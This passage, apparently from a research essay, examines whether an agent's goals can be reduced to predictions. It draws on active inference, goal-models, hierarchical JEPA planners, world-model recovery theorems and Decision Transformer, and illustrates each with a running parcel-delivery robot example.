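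These replies can explain motivation, but they weaken the claim that predictions are enough. They divide predictions into those the agent may revise in response to evidence and those it has to fulfil by acting, which is the same as the distinction between directions of fit. To know what an agent will do, one has to know which predictions are in which group. Calling both groups "predictions" may be useful to a neuroscientist looking for one process throughout the brain, but it doesn't remove the need to describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

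### Which version of the theory Leventov's agents belong to

Much of this dispute concerns older models, in which strong predictions drive movement directly. Leventov's agents instead compare plans by their expected free energy. Junker and colleagues argue that the two approaches are separate theories and that the second includes desires, even if its supporters call them something else.

Their argument rests on how the standard models store information. One table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. A second, B, gives the probability of each next state under each plan. A third, C, contains the preferred outcomes. As the agent explores, it revises A and B to match its surroundings, but its observations usually don't change C.

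Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red in an entirely blue environment. It learns to expect blue everywhere and records this correctly in A, but it still prefers red. They conclude that the agent has separate beliefs and desires, because it can expect one thing and prefer another.

An obvious objection to calling a preferred outcome a goal is that active inference defines preferences as beliefs. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes an agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, which can have either direction of fit depending on how the agent uses it. The agent ranks its plans by preferred outcomes, which do not follow its beliefs about the environment, so in their view these outcomes function as desires.

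That seems right for the parcel robot. The number 0.9 has the mathematical form of a prediction, but the robot doesn't use it to forecast whether it will succeed. After a hundred failed deliveries, an ordinary prediction of success should fall, while P(o) stays at the value the designer set.

A more radical argument, based on the free energy principle, is that goals and desires may not exist at all if everything that persists is only minimising free energy. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. On the first, it describes the mechanism inside every lasting system, and it would rule out desires if every such mechanism did. On the second, it means only that we can redescribe these systems as if they minimised free energy. This leaves open what is inside them, so the mechanism may well contain goals. Redescribing a system this way is like attributing a behavioural goal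 to it, with free energy minimisation in place of the goal.

The case against Humean desires would also be stronger if active inference allowed for intentions but not for goals. Friston and colleagues treat an intended state as a prior belief that the agent will bring that state about. Junker and colleagues doubt that such a belief is distinct enough to count as an intention in the philosophical sense, since an intention is supposed to settle a choice between equally attractive options and organise further planning. Even if they are right, a mechanism that fixes an end state and penalises actions that lead away from it contains a represented goal in the sense used here.

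### Preferences learned from experience

Goals could derive from predictions if the agent learned its preferred outcomes from what it observes, using the same rule by which it learns about its surroundings. Sajid and others built such an agent in 2021. According to Junker and colleagues, it first explores and learns what to expect, then starts counting outcomes. The more often it has observed an outcome, the more it prefers and seeks it.

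Sajid and others acknowledge that the method can produce unwanted preferences. In simulations where the agent met obstacles more often than the goal state, it learned to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a diner who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night. A real diner can decide after one mouthful that a dish is disgusting, which can't be learned from how often the dish is served.

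Suppose the parcel robot learned its preferences in this way after storms had kept it in the depot on nine of its first ten days. Its preferred distribution would become 0.1 for "delivered" and 0.9 for "not delivered", the reversed preferences from earlier. Staying in the depot would then score best of its three plans, so the robot would usually remain there after the storms had passed, as in the dark-room problem.

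Junker and colleagues report a related difficulty that Klein raised in 2020. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make an animal drink only if it resists contrary evidence. Otherwise the animal could take a long thirsty spell as a sign that the prediction was false. But if the animal learns that the water is contaminated, it ought to give the prediction up. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but then it would need an endless list of further exceptions. An animal whose desires are separate from its beliefs can stop wanting the water without changing its other beliefs.

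Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot be both simple and complete. If it keeps one kind of state and one rule for updating it, it cannot explain how agents learn what is worth wanting. It can explain this by adding values that the agent updates separately, but that makes it less simple. This is less of a problem for engineers, who can accept a less unified theory. Friston and colleagues note that designers usually specify both preferred outcomes and intended states by hand, although an agent can also learn them. When a designer specifies them, P(o) comes from what the designer wants rather than from the agent's predictions.

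### Goals in the form of world models

Ngo's goal-models describe the world as the agent wants it to be, so they resemble beliefs but remain separate from them. One advantage, according to *On Goal-Models*, is that the distance between a belief and a goal is meaningful, which isn't true of a belief and a utility function. Active inference already has such a measure, the risk of a plan.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can assign a number to almost any situation, but in the usual examples that number depends only on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model can capture much more of an ideal such as Ngo's cathedral, but may give little help in comparing outcomes far from it.

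For the same reason, a goal-model is most useful to an agent that is already close to its goal. A chief executive can keep checking whether the company is on course and correct it if not. A school pupil who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to do this, and first has to compare several plans by their chances of success. So even on Ngo's account, an agent with a distant goal needs predictions, plans, and a standard for choosing between those plans.

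Ngo suggests that people get this standard from their identities. Someone who thinks of herself as a good person chooses goals and plans that fit that image and may ignore evidence against it. This doesn't explain what makes one identity preferable to another, which a reader of the post asked about. One answer in the discussion was that the preferred identity fits better with earlier ones, and that the earliest grew out of whatever the brain's chemistry had rewarded. If so, identities ultimately come from reward, which is not a prediction.

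A commenter adds that goal-models may be more useful than bare numbers when something an agent's values rely on turns out not to exist. A list of scores gives no guidance on how to repair those values, but a goal-model might, because it also represents how the parts of the goal relate to each other. Suppose the parcel robot arrives to find the house demolished. A score for "parcel at the house" is now useless, but a model of why the parcel was going there might lead the robot to look for the person who lived in the house. Ngo's proposal doesn't include an algorithm that would show whether a robot could do this in practice.

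Ngo also says in the discussion that both kinds of model predict observations as well as actions, and that they differ mainly in emphasis. This partly concedes Leventov's point, because if goals and beliefs have the same form, an engineer inspecting the system could not tell them apart by form alone. But goals and beliefs are still used differently, and the reversed preferences show how much that difference matters.

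### Predicting a choice and making one

Active inference also blurs the distinction between predicting an action and deciding to take it, because its agents choose a plan by inferring which one they will follow. The probability of 0.61 that the robot gives the bridge plan is formally a belief about its own behaviour, and it is also the probability with which the robot picks the bridge.

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that we answer different questions when we predict and when we decide. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because you see some advantage in losing. You expect to lose either way, but your reasons for the prediction are evidence that a loss is likely, while your reasons for the decision are considerations in favour of losing. In one of her examples, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain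 and tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk. You believe them and so predict that you will go, but the prediction doesn't get you walking, because you still have to make the decision.

The robot's 0.61 looks like a decision by this standard. An observer could reach the same figure as a prediction, by counting how often the robot had taken the bridge in the past, but the robot calculates it from how closely each plan's outcomes match its preferences. If those preferences change, so does the robot's figure, even though its record of past trips is the same.

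Hieronymi does not think that predicting what you will do and deciding what to do have to be kept separate. Suppose a friend who knows you well says that you will adopt a child, and you believe her, although you have not yet decided. You can keep weighing the reasons while still believing her. Similarly, a planning agent can take account of what it expects to decide later. The robot might set off towards the bridge partly because it predicts that it would turn back if it met a barrier.

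Contributors to forums on AI safety have recently argued on practical grounds for separating preferences from predictions more strictly. If an agent's preferences affect which futures it simulates, it may treat bad outcomes as unlikely because they are bad, and then be unprepared when they occur. If the robot's preference for delivery influenced its forecast, so that after seeing the barrier it still gave the bridge plan a 0.9 chance of success, the plan's risk would be zero, the best possible score, and the robot would probably drive on towards the barrier. The contributors recommend simulating the future as impartially as possible, applying preferences only to the choice of the next action, and leaving later choices to the agent's later self. This is close to Leventov's loop, but it works only if the agent's preferences are separate from its predictions.

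Others reply that predictions and plans can't be completely separated when the plan is large. A writer deciding who a blog post is for needs to predict whether it will include a certain idea, but the writer hasn't yet decided whether to include it. While working on one part of the plan, the writer treats the other parts as predictions, then treats them as choices when turning to them. The problem may get worse as an agent becomes more capable, because its own choices become harder to predict. This is a good reason to doubt that predictions and plans are always distinct, but not a reason to drop preferences, since the writer needs some idea of what would make the post good whichever part they are working on.

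## Are the intermediate states in a plan goals?

Preferred outcomes and intended states can last as long as the agent does, but Leventov called the states on the way to them tentative predictions in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*. We can test whether a particular state is a goal or a prediction by disturbing the agent so that it is no longer on course to reach that state. The state works as a goal if the agent acts to get back on course for it, and was only a prediction if the agent revises its forecast and carries on without it.

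After seeing the barrier, the parcel robot picks the tunnel with probability 0.82. It drops the bridge from its plan but keeps the house as its destination. Its preferred probability of delivery is still 0.9, which no forecast that accounts for the barrier would support.

If the tunnel also closes, each route has a 0.05 chance of success and a risk of 1.99, while staying put has a risk of 2.303. With γ = 1, the robot still tries one of the routes with probability 0.73, even though it now expects either one to fail.

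The robot may have left the bridge closed only because it couldn't open it. If it could lift the barrier, and doing so brought the chance of delivery by the bridge back to 0.8, lifting it would be part of the best plan and the robot would probably do it. But if the robot then learned that the tunnel had a 0.9 chance of being open, the barrier would no longer be worth lifting. A single disturbance can therefore make a waypoint look like an end. To distinguish them, we have to offer the agent a better route and see whether it still restores the state.

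Some waypoints are harder to drop than others, like the key to the locked door. These are the probabilities that the robot's chosen plan includes each state, if it has only its original two plans:

| State | Before the barrier | After the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| On the bridge | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| In the tunnel | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Across the river | 1 | 1 |

No change in the two routes' chances removes the crossing from the plan.

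### Aiming at what many plans share

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), John Wentworth recommends that people aim at states of this kind. His first example is an American high-school student who wants to be a doctor. The student plans to get into college, get into medical school, and then complete a residency, and at each stage works to make the next one happen. Wentworth says the student treats the plan as an "optimization target", something to bring about. This probably works well for someone who definitely wants to be a doctor, because the steps are known.

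Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no such route. Nobody had built one, the existing theories didn't work, and surprises were to be expected. Wentworth thinks this person should make several plans, treat each as a forecast of how the work might go, and aim at "robust bottlenecks", which are problems that stand in the way of many different plans. For example, the inventor could learn to build prototypes quickly and find ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Wentworth suggests that this work might have revealed the importance of very pure silicon, which turned out to be one of the keys to the problem.

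He gives the student similar advice. If medicine turns out to be the wrong career, or the entrance exam goes badly, a degree that is useful for many careers would be worth more than a pre-medical one.

In 2022, Leventov replied that Wentworth's title is misleading, because people still aim at the outcomes of plans. He counted solving a bottleneck as an outcome too, so he read Wentworth as advising people to start with the subgoals that would help on the most routes. This reply gives subgoals a larger role than Leventov's 2023 remark about tentative predictions.

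I think Leventov is right about the outcomes, but Wentworth's own research complicates the idea that ends are stable and waypoints are not. He had planned to make AI systems pursue human values, then decided that corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction by people) was probably a better target. He kept almost the same research agenda because both plans had roughly the same bottlenecks. His intermediate aims survived the change of target, although his wider aim of solving the alignment problem did too. Similarly, if the parcel's recipient moved to another house on the far bank, the robot would need a new destination but would still have to cross the river.

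### The conditions attached to a subgoal

An agent that does pursue a waypoint usually has to do more than reach it. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a subgoal comes with implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder. They imagine a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success and has to bake a cake for a customer. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, and so has reason not to waste ingredients or break tools. Other chefs need eggs too, so the chef should put the leftover eggs back where the others will look.

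If reaching the bridge were the parcel robot's only goal, it could leave the parcel behind to save power. To complete the delivery, it has to reach the bridge with the parcel and enough charge for the rest of the trip. A list of waypoints leaves out these conditions, whereas a full plan includes the later steps that depend on them. This is a good reason to describe the robot by its plans.

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* makes a related point about value. An end has a value of its own whatever happens later, while the value of a means depends on the future that the agent expects to follow. Adding the two together can count the same value twice. A robot that scored one point for reaching the bridge and another for delivering the parcel would make this mistake, and might choose the bridge when the tunnel was more likely to succeed. (Training can have a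 similar effect, by hardening a waypoint into a target that the agent pursues for its own sake.)

Wentworth and Lorell also ask whether an AI needs terminal goals. Perhaps all its goals could be instrumental, with constraints against interfering with what most other goals require. In the restaurant, those requirements would be clean plates, free counter space and money.

A commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and saw no reason for such an AI to respect agents with different ends. A reply suggested that roughly the same constraints may apply to many subgoals of many different ends, in which case an agent could respect the constraints without referring to any particular end. The commenter then distinguished two ways to protect an end while working on a subgoal. An agent can check each action against the end, which requires having that end, or it can protect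 the end without having it by making only local and reversible changes. Whether suitable constraints exist is an open question that Wentworth and Lorell list as a topic for research.

### Reasons to keep a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions a role that tentative predictions could not play. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, attributes to him the view that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and shifts a person's reasoning from ends to means. For example, someone who has decided to visit a friend by train looks up the timetable and does not keep reconsidering whether to go.

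Rational coherence alone does not explain why a traveller should keep her intention to catch a train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether someone ought to have an attitude from whether it coheres with her other attitudes. If the traveller keeps the intention but refuses to go to the station, she is incoherent, but she could fix this by giving up the trip.

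A more practical reason is that constant replanning takes time and can make an agent dither. Suppose the parcel robot draws a new plan at each of three junctions where it can still turn towards either the bridge or the tunnel. If the original scores don't change, it picks the bridge with probability 0.61 each time. The chance that it picks the same route all three times is 0.61³ + 0.39³, or about 0.29, so it changes route at least once on about 71% of trips. Raising γ to 10 reduces this to about 3%. But even a robot that always takes the best plan will dither if two plans are almost tied and minor new information keeps changing which one ranks higher.

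The robot can commit to crossing the bridge without becoming any more confident that the bridge is open. Hieronymi distinguishes reasons for predicting from reasons for deciding, and uses the distinction to explain why nobody can believe something at will. Saving the effort of reconsidering is a reason to stand by a decision, but it is not evidence for a prediction. The word "prediction" therefore doesn't cover an agent's commitment to an intermediate state.

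*Plans, Planning, and Intention* rejects both of Bratman's claims on the basis of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the value of actions from their outcomes. Some of these agents also learn a world model, which they use to plan by simulating series of future decisions and calculating the expected outcomes. According to the abstract, this simulation is deliberation, so an intention can at best form at the same time as planning, not before it. The agent also cannot settle on an end before it considers the means, because an option's value depends on the chain of states and actions that leads to its outcome.

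The abstract's evidence comes from tasks with several stages, where the first choice affects which options are likely to be available later. Researchers frequently find that first choices depend on both these probabilities and the second-stage rewards. This is good evidence that people consider means when they deliberate. It tells us less about commitment, since a short series of choices gives an agent little reason to stick to a plan. Bratman could be wrong about the order in which people think and still be right that keeping a decision is useful.

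### Predicted states as targets

These issues also arise in engineering robots that plan at several levels. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed a design for such agents called H-JEPA (hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA predicts a compressed description of what it will observe, called a latent state, instead of every pixel. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun proposed that agents learn to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, then use these predictions to plan. LeCun did not specify a training objective or a learning algorithm.

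*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an early system with a single level that learned first from internet video, then from 62 hours of unlabelled recordings of robots handling objects. In new environments, it could plan tasks that involved grasping objects, but only if people supplied the subgoals.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced these supplied subgoals with predictions. Its system has two world models, F₁ for short steps and F₂ for long ones. The upper planner chooses among "macro-actions", each of which summarises a series of ordinary actions. If z is the present latent state and g is the latent state of a picture of the finished task, the upper planner looks for the macro-actions m₁, …, m_H that minimise

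‖g − F₂(m₁, …, m_H; z)‖

This is the distance between the goal and the predicted final state. The first macro-action in the best sequence leads to a predicted state, s = F₂(m₁; z). The lower planner then looks for the ordinary actions a₁, …, a_h that minimise

‖s − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖

The upper planner produces s as a prediction, but the lower planner uses it the way the upper planner uses g, so s is a represented goal for the lower planner. The states predicted after s are merely predictions, as Leventov says, because the lower planner never aims at them in that round of planning.

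The researchers gave a real robot arm a single goal image for each task. With both levels of the planner, the arm moved a cup to its target in 70% of 50 trials and a box in 60%, and it succeeded in 70% of 35 trials with drawers. With only the lower level, the success rates were 0%, 0% and 30%, respectively. To move a cup, the arm may have to temporarily move further from the goal, and a planner that tries to get closer at every stage can get stuck. The upper level avoids this by providing a nearer target.

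Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built a version of LeCun's design in *H-JEPA* (2026). Each level has its own kind of latent state. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the upper levels kept track of its position but lost much of the detail about its legs. The lower level's target therefore specified where the robot should be but largely left open how its legs should be arranged. A three-level planner succeeded on 73% of tasks, compared with 18% for a one-level planner.

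Zhang and colleagues tested whether these gains could come from the upper levels' simpler description of the goal, without subgoals. They had the lowest level plan alone but measured its distance from the goal using that description. In the three-level model, this succeeded at most 22% of the time, so most of the gain depended on the full hierarchy. The full hierarchy also searches with the upper levels' world models, however, so the subgoals may not explain all of it.

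Subgoals seem to help because they give the lower planner a better guide to progress. In further measurements along routes taken by an expert, the distance to the final goal sometimes stalled or increased, while the distance to the next subgoal fell much more consistently. But adding more levels did not always help. On Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the three-level planner did poorly, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to provide enough training data.

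### How long to keep a subgoal

These systems differ in how long a predicted state remains a target. The robot arm's two planners replan at every step, so a subgoal may last only one step. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner with four levels, whose predictions cover 5, 10, 20 and 40 time steps. The planner acts for 10 steps before it plans again, which is long enough to finish pursuing the second level's first target. The first targets of the third and fourth levels are then still 10 and 30 steps away, and the planner can replace them.

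The planner in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) keeps its subgoals for longer, pursuing all those in its upper-level plan, in order, before it makes a new plan. In *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), the final goal stays in place throughout, but the planner follows subgoals for only a fixed number of rounds. It then aims directly at the final goal, because the upper level's description omits details needed to reach that goal precisely.

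*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) compared replanning with commitment on Push-T. In one version, the upper planner periodically made a new plan and passed only its first subgoal to the lower planner. In the other, it planned once at the start, stored a list of subgoals and moved to the next after a fixed time. The lower planner kept replanning its movements in both versions.

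When the goal was 50 time steps from the start, the planner that kept its subgoals succeeded in 64.0% of trials, compared with 48.7% for the one that replaced them and 52.7% for a planner without subgoals. At 75 steps, replacing the subgoals worked best, with a success rate of 32.7%, compared with 22.0% for keeping them and 18.0% for planning without them. Caselli and colleagues suggest that repeated replanning can disrupt a good sequence of subgoals at medium range. Over longer distances, the original sequence becomes less reliable, and an agent that sticks to it cannot correct its mistakes.

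These figures are averages over three random seeds, using the best settings found for each method, on one task and with a small model. The exact distances at which commitment helps will therefore not carry over to other robots. But the experiment shows that an agent can do better by treating an intermediate state as a goal for a while than by being free to abandon it at every step, provided that its prediction was good enough.

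The predicted intermediate states often aren't good enough to serve as goals for the lower planner. In an earlier version of the same system, the upper planner could consider any macro-action, including ones unlike anything in its training data. It found sequences that seemed to end very close to the goal but passed through badly predicted intermediate states. The average squared error for the first predicted state was 0.347, compared with 0.081 for real macro-actions from recorded episodes. For the second state, it was 0.011, compared with 0.216. The planner had improved the end of its predicted route by making the middle less accurate, and the middle was the part that the lower planner had to follow.

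With the goal 50 steps away, this version succeeded in 38.7% of trials. When the researchers supplied real future states from the recordings as subgoals, success rose to 73.3%. The lower planner was therefore quite capable of pursuing good subgoals. Restricting the upper planner to macro-actions similar to those in the training data gave the 48.7% reported above.

An agent can find better subgoals without more searching. Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, used recorded trajectories to train a small network that guides the upper world model directly to a subgoal. This raised success by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and matched the original search on the fourth. It also made upper-level planning more than a hundred times faster. An agent can therefore keep revising its subgoals without searching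 through new upper-level plans each time. Replanning then takes much less time, though the agent may still dither.

Suppose the parcel robot has a route planner and a steering controller. The route planner predicts that the robot will soon be at the bridge, and the controller takes that state as its target. If a gust of wind pushes the robot sideways, the controller steers it back towards the bridge. If the robot detects a barrier, the route planner revises its prediction and gives the controller a new target. "At the bridge" is therefore a prediction for the route planner and a goal for the controller, even if the robot stores it only once. Leventov's description is right about the route planner, but the controller cannot change its target until the route planner revises its prediction.

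## Can an agent have goals without a predictive model, or a predictive model without goals?

The parcel robot has both goals and predictions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. If a capable agent could pursue goals without predicting anything, predictions could hardly matter more than goals. Leventov would be largely right if a predictor without goals could do everything agents do.

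Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently without a model by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. But in 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model by setting the agent tasks and watching what it does.

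### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. (This excludes a robot that could lose its parcel in the river for good.)

A goal is a set of states that the agent has to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and a task can let the agent choose between sequences. For example, the maintenance robot can either repair a machine or report the fault. The depth of a task, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

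The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns one definite action. Its failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would deliver a parcel with probability 0.8, a robot with δ = 0.1 must deliver it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design, training or rationality.

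To see how the proof works, suppose that the bridge opens or closes at random before each attempt to cross it, and that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. We want to learn this number from the robot's behaviour alone, so we give it a choice of two tasks:

- turn left, then make ten attempts, of which at most r succeed
- turn right, then make ten attempts, of which more than r succeed

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it does best by picking the more likely result. When r is 7, the first result has a probability of 0.32, so a perfect robot turns right. When r is 8, the first result has a probability of 0.62, so the robot turns left. It switches at eight out of ten, so we estimate the chance of crossing as 0.8, without looking inside the robot or watching it attempt the bridge. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives us the whole world model.

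An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, and a small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Failure rate δ | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.189 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
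| 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.566 | 0.179 | 0.057 |

The recovered model is more accurate when the agent is more competent or its tasks are longer. An agent that is bad at very long tasks (δ = 0.9, n = 1,001) must encode the bridge's chances about as accurately as one that is good at moderately long tasks (δ = 0.1, n = 101).

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a crossing fails in some particular way with probability 0.01, the error bound is 0.015 for δ = 0.1 and n = 101, so the agent could treat that failure as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

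Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

### What the theorem leaves out

Agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goals with its next action, it can act optimally even though we can't infer the size of any transition probability from its choices. It only needs to know which action is best. A robot that had to cross the river in one move would choose the bridge whether the chances of success by the bridge and the other route were 0.8 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. A thermostat is roughly this type of system.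 We can attribute to it the goal of keeping a room warm, although it predicts nothing.

The original theorem also excludes agents that randomise, such as the active inference robot, which picks the bridge with probability 0.61. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to these agents if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could choose between two tasks by tossing a coin, and we would then learn nothing from its choices.

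Cifuentes shows that simpler tasks are also enough. Suppose a perfect robot can aim for either one failed crossing or several successful crossings in a row. If it chooses seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes, then the chance of a successful crossing must be between about 0.797 and 0.812.

Another extension covers agents that cannot observe the whole state. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must still encode the transition probabilities to do well, because the tasks refer to real states, which the agent may reach without knowing it. If the tasks referred only to observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of a model we could then recover. The proof also assumes that tasks have no deadlines, since an agent with unlimited time can reach any state by moving at random. Cifuentes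 warns that the result might be false if the agent were penalized for being slow.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant lookup table, like the one in the program that plays noughts and crosses, would also satisfy the theorem if it listed the right action for every task and history.

The theorem supports Leventov's view about predictions but not about goals. It implies that any agent with broad, long-range competence must encode predictive information about its surroundings, but it assumes that the agent receives goals and is good at reaching them.

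Richens and colleagues also relate their result to two older methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, although it may require observing the agent in several environments. The theorem adds the missing case, deriving the world model from a policy and its goals. Because planning requires a goal as well as a world model, a world model alone doesn't determine what an agent will do, as in the example of the robot with reversed preferences.

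### Asking what a successful robot did

According to the theorem, a capable agent needs a predictive model, but this doesn't settle whether a predictive model can exist without an agent. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that came close to choosing actions by prediction alone. The system was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on records of past behaviour. Each record listed, for every step, the total reward still to come, the state and the action. The network learned to predict each action from what came before it in the record.

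A user gives the network the total reward they want and the current state. The network predicts which action would appear in a record with that total, and the system performs it. The system then lowers the target by any reward it has received and repeats the process. The system does not estimate how good each action is or search for the best one.

In a simple illustration, Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from a destination. When they asked for the highest possible reward, the network produced the shortest routes, even though its training data included no expert examples. They also trained the system on four Atari games, using 1% of an earlier agent's experience. It was competitive with a leading reinforcement learning method on three of them, but on Qbert it scored 15 to the other method's 104, on a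 scale where a professional player scores 100.

This method has a flaw that a small example makes obvious. Suppose that past parcel robots took the tunnel on 90% of trips and delivered with probability 0.5, and took the bridge on 10% of trips and delivered with probability 0.8. The log then contains

- successful tunnel trips: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of all trips
- successful bridge trips: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of all trips

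A successful robot took the tunnel with probability 0.45/0.53 = 0.85. This prediction is accurate, but a robot that acts on it will usually take the worse route, because the probability of a route given success depends partly on how popular the route was. To choose well, the robot needs the probability of success given each route.

Acting on the answer still helps a little. The new robots take the bridge on 15% of trips instead of 10%, which raises their overall success rate from 0.53 to 0.545. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating successful behaviour exactly never makes performance worse. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the options' success rates divided by the square of their mean, which is 0.0081/0.2809, or about 3%, for the tunnel log. The gain is very small when the options are nearly equal. In Russo's example,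 two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, past agents chose them equally often, and imitating the successes closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

The problem is worse when success depends on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game with one action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles that sometimes give a large reward. Systems that predict actions from a desired reward fail in this game even with infinite data, because the records of good results include lucky gambles. A policy can imitate the actions in those records but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". This difficulty does not arise in environments without chance.

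Repeated imitation can correct the bias towards popular actions. Suppose a new generation of robots imitates the successes in the log, the next generation imitates that generation's successes, and so on. Each round multiplies a route's share by its success rate and rescales the shares so they add up to 1. The bridge's share is 0.15 after one round, 0.42 after four, 0.54 after five and 0.92 after ten. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds lead to the best policy that uses only actions the first generation sometimes took. Later robots will therefore never take the ferry if no past robot did.

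The Decision Transformer has no utility function, as a commenter on *On Goal-Models* points out, and may be unable to estimate how likely it is to reach the requested outcome. It has no goal until a user supplies one, in this case by deciding that delivery counts as success. Without a goal, it reproduces the typical behaviour in its data. In the tunnel log, a failed robot took the tunnel with probability 0.96, and further rounds of imitating failures would make the robots take the tunnel almost every time. Imitating successes would eventually lead them to the bridge. Switching the requested outcome from success to failure therefore has the same effect as reversing the preferred outcomes in the active inference robot.

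The same commenter notes another weakness, which is that the predicted action depends on what past agents did afterwards. If most robots that crossed the bridge then got lost on the far bank, the log would make crossing a less likely prediction, even for a robot that knows the way from there.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A predictor can also confuse an action's effects with what the action reveals about whoever performed it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on these episodes correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

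Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks either box with probability 0.5, as the expert's record suggests. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and so as proof that the prize is in that box. It therefore predicts success with certainty, although the true probability is still 0.5.

Imagine a delivery log from drivers who listened to traffic reports and took the bridge only when it was open. Every bridge trip in the log ended in a delivery. A parcel robot without a radio might predict from this log that taking the bridge always works, although the bridge is open only 80% of the time. The robot's choice to take the bridge isn't evidence that it is open, as a driver's was, because the robot hasn't heard the traffic reports.

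Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the system's own actions as interventions. In the usual notation, P(prize | a) is the chance of finding the prize given that someone in the record chose box a, and P(prize | do(a)) is the chance if the system itself makes that choice. In the example, the first is 1 and the second is 0.5. Calculating the second requires knowing which variables influence which, and this may be impossible to learn from the record of actions and results alone. The two probabilities are equal if the system can see the hidden factor, for example if the robot's camera shows whether the bridge is open.

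Conditioning a model on a desired outcome can cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, so it provides no evidence about the world. But a model that conditions on success will infer that the hidden circumstances are favourable. If someone uses the traffic log to predict a trip given that it crosses the bridge successfully, the prediction will assume that the bridge is open.

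This narrows what "prediction" can mean in Leventov's claim. To choose well, an agent needs predictions of what would follow from its own actions, not just accurate predictions in general. A world model provides these, unlike a record of what usually happens.

### Predictors that depict agents

Language models begin as predictors of text. On the simulator view, such a model has no goals about the world, but it can produce text by characters who have them. *FAQ*, a forum post about "goal agnosticism", applies this to chess. If the preceding text suggests a strong player, a good predictor will continue with strong moves, and we can usefully say that the depicted player wants to win. The predictor itself does not favour winning, because it would predict blunders if the text suggested a beginner.

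The argument for this view depends on how prediction training works. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* considers an ideal predictor, whose probabilities are always well calibrated. If it altered a prediction to bring about some later event, that prediction would become less accurate, and the predictor would no longer be ideal. An ideal predictor therefore cannot pursue goals beyond the current prediction, even when it depicts someone who schemes. One could say its goal is to predict well, but this goal concerns only its own output and gives it no reason to change anything else.

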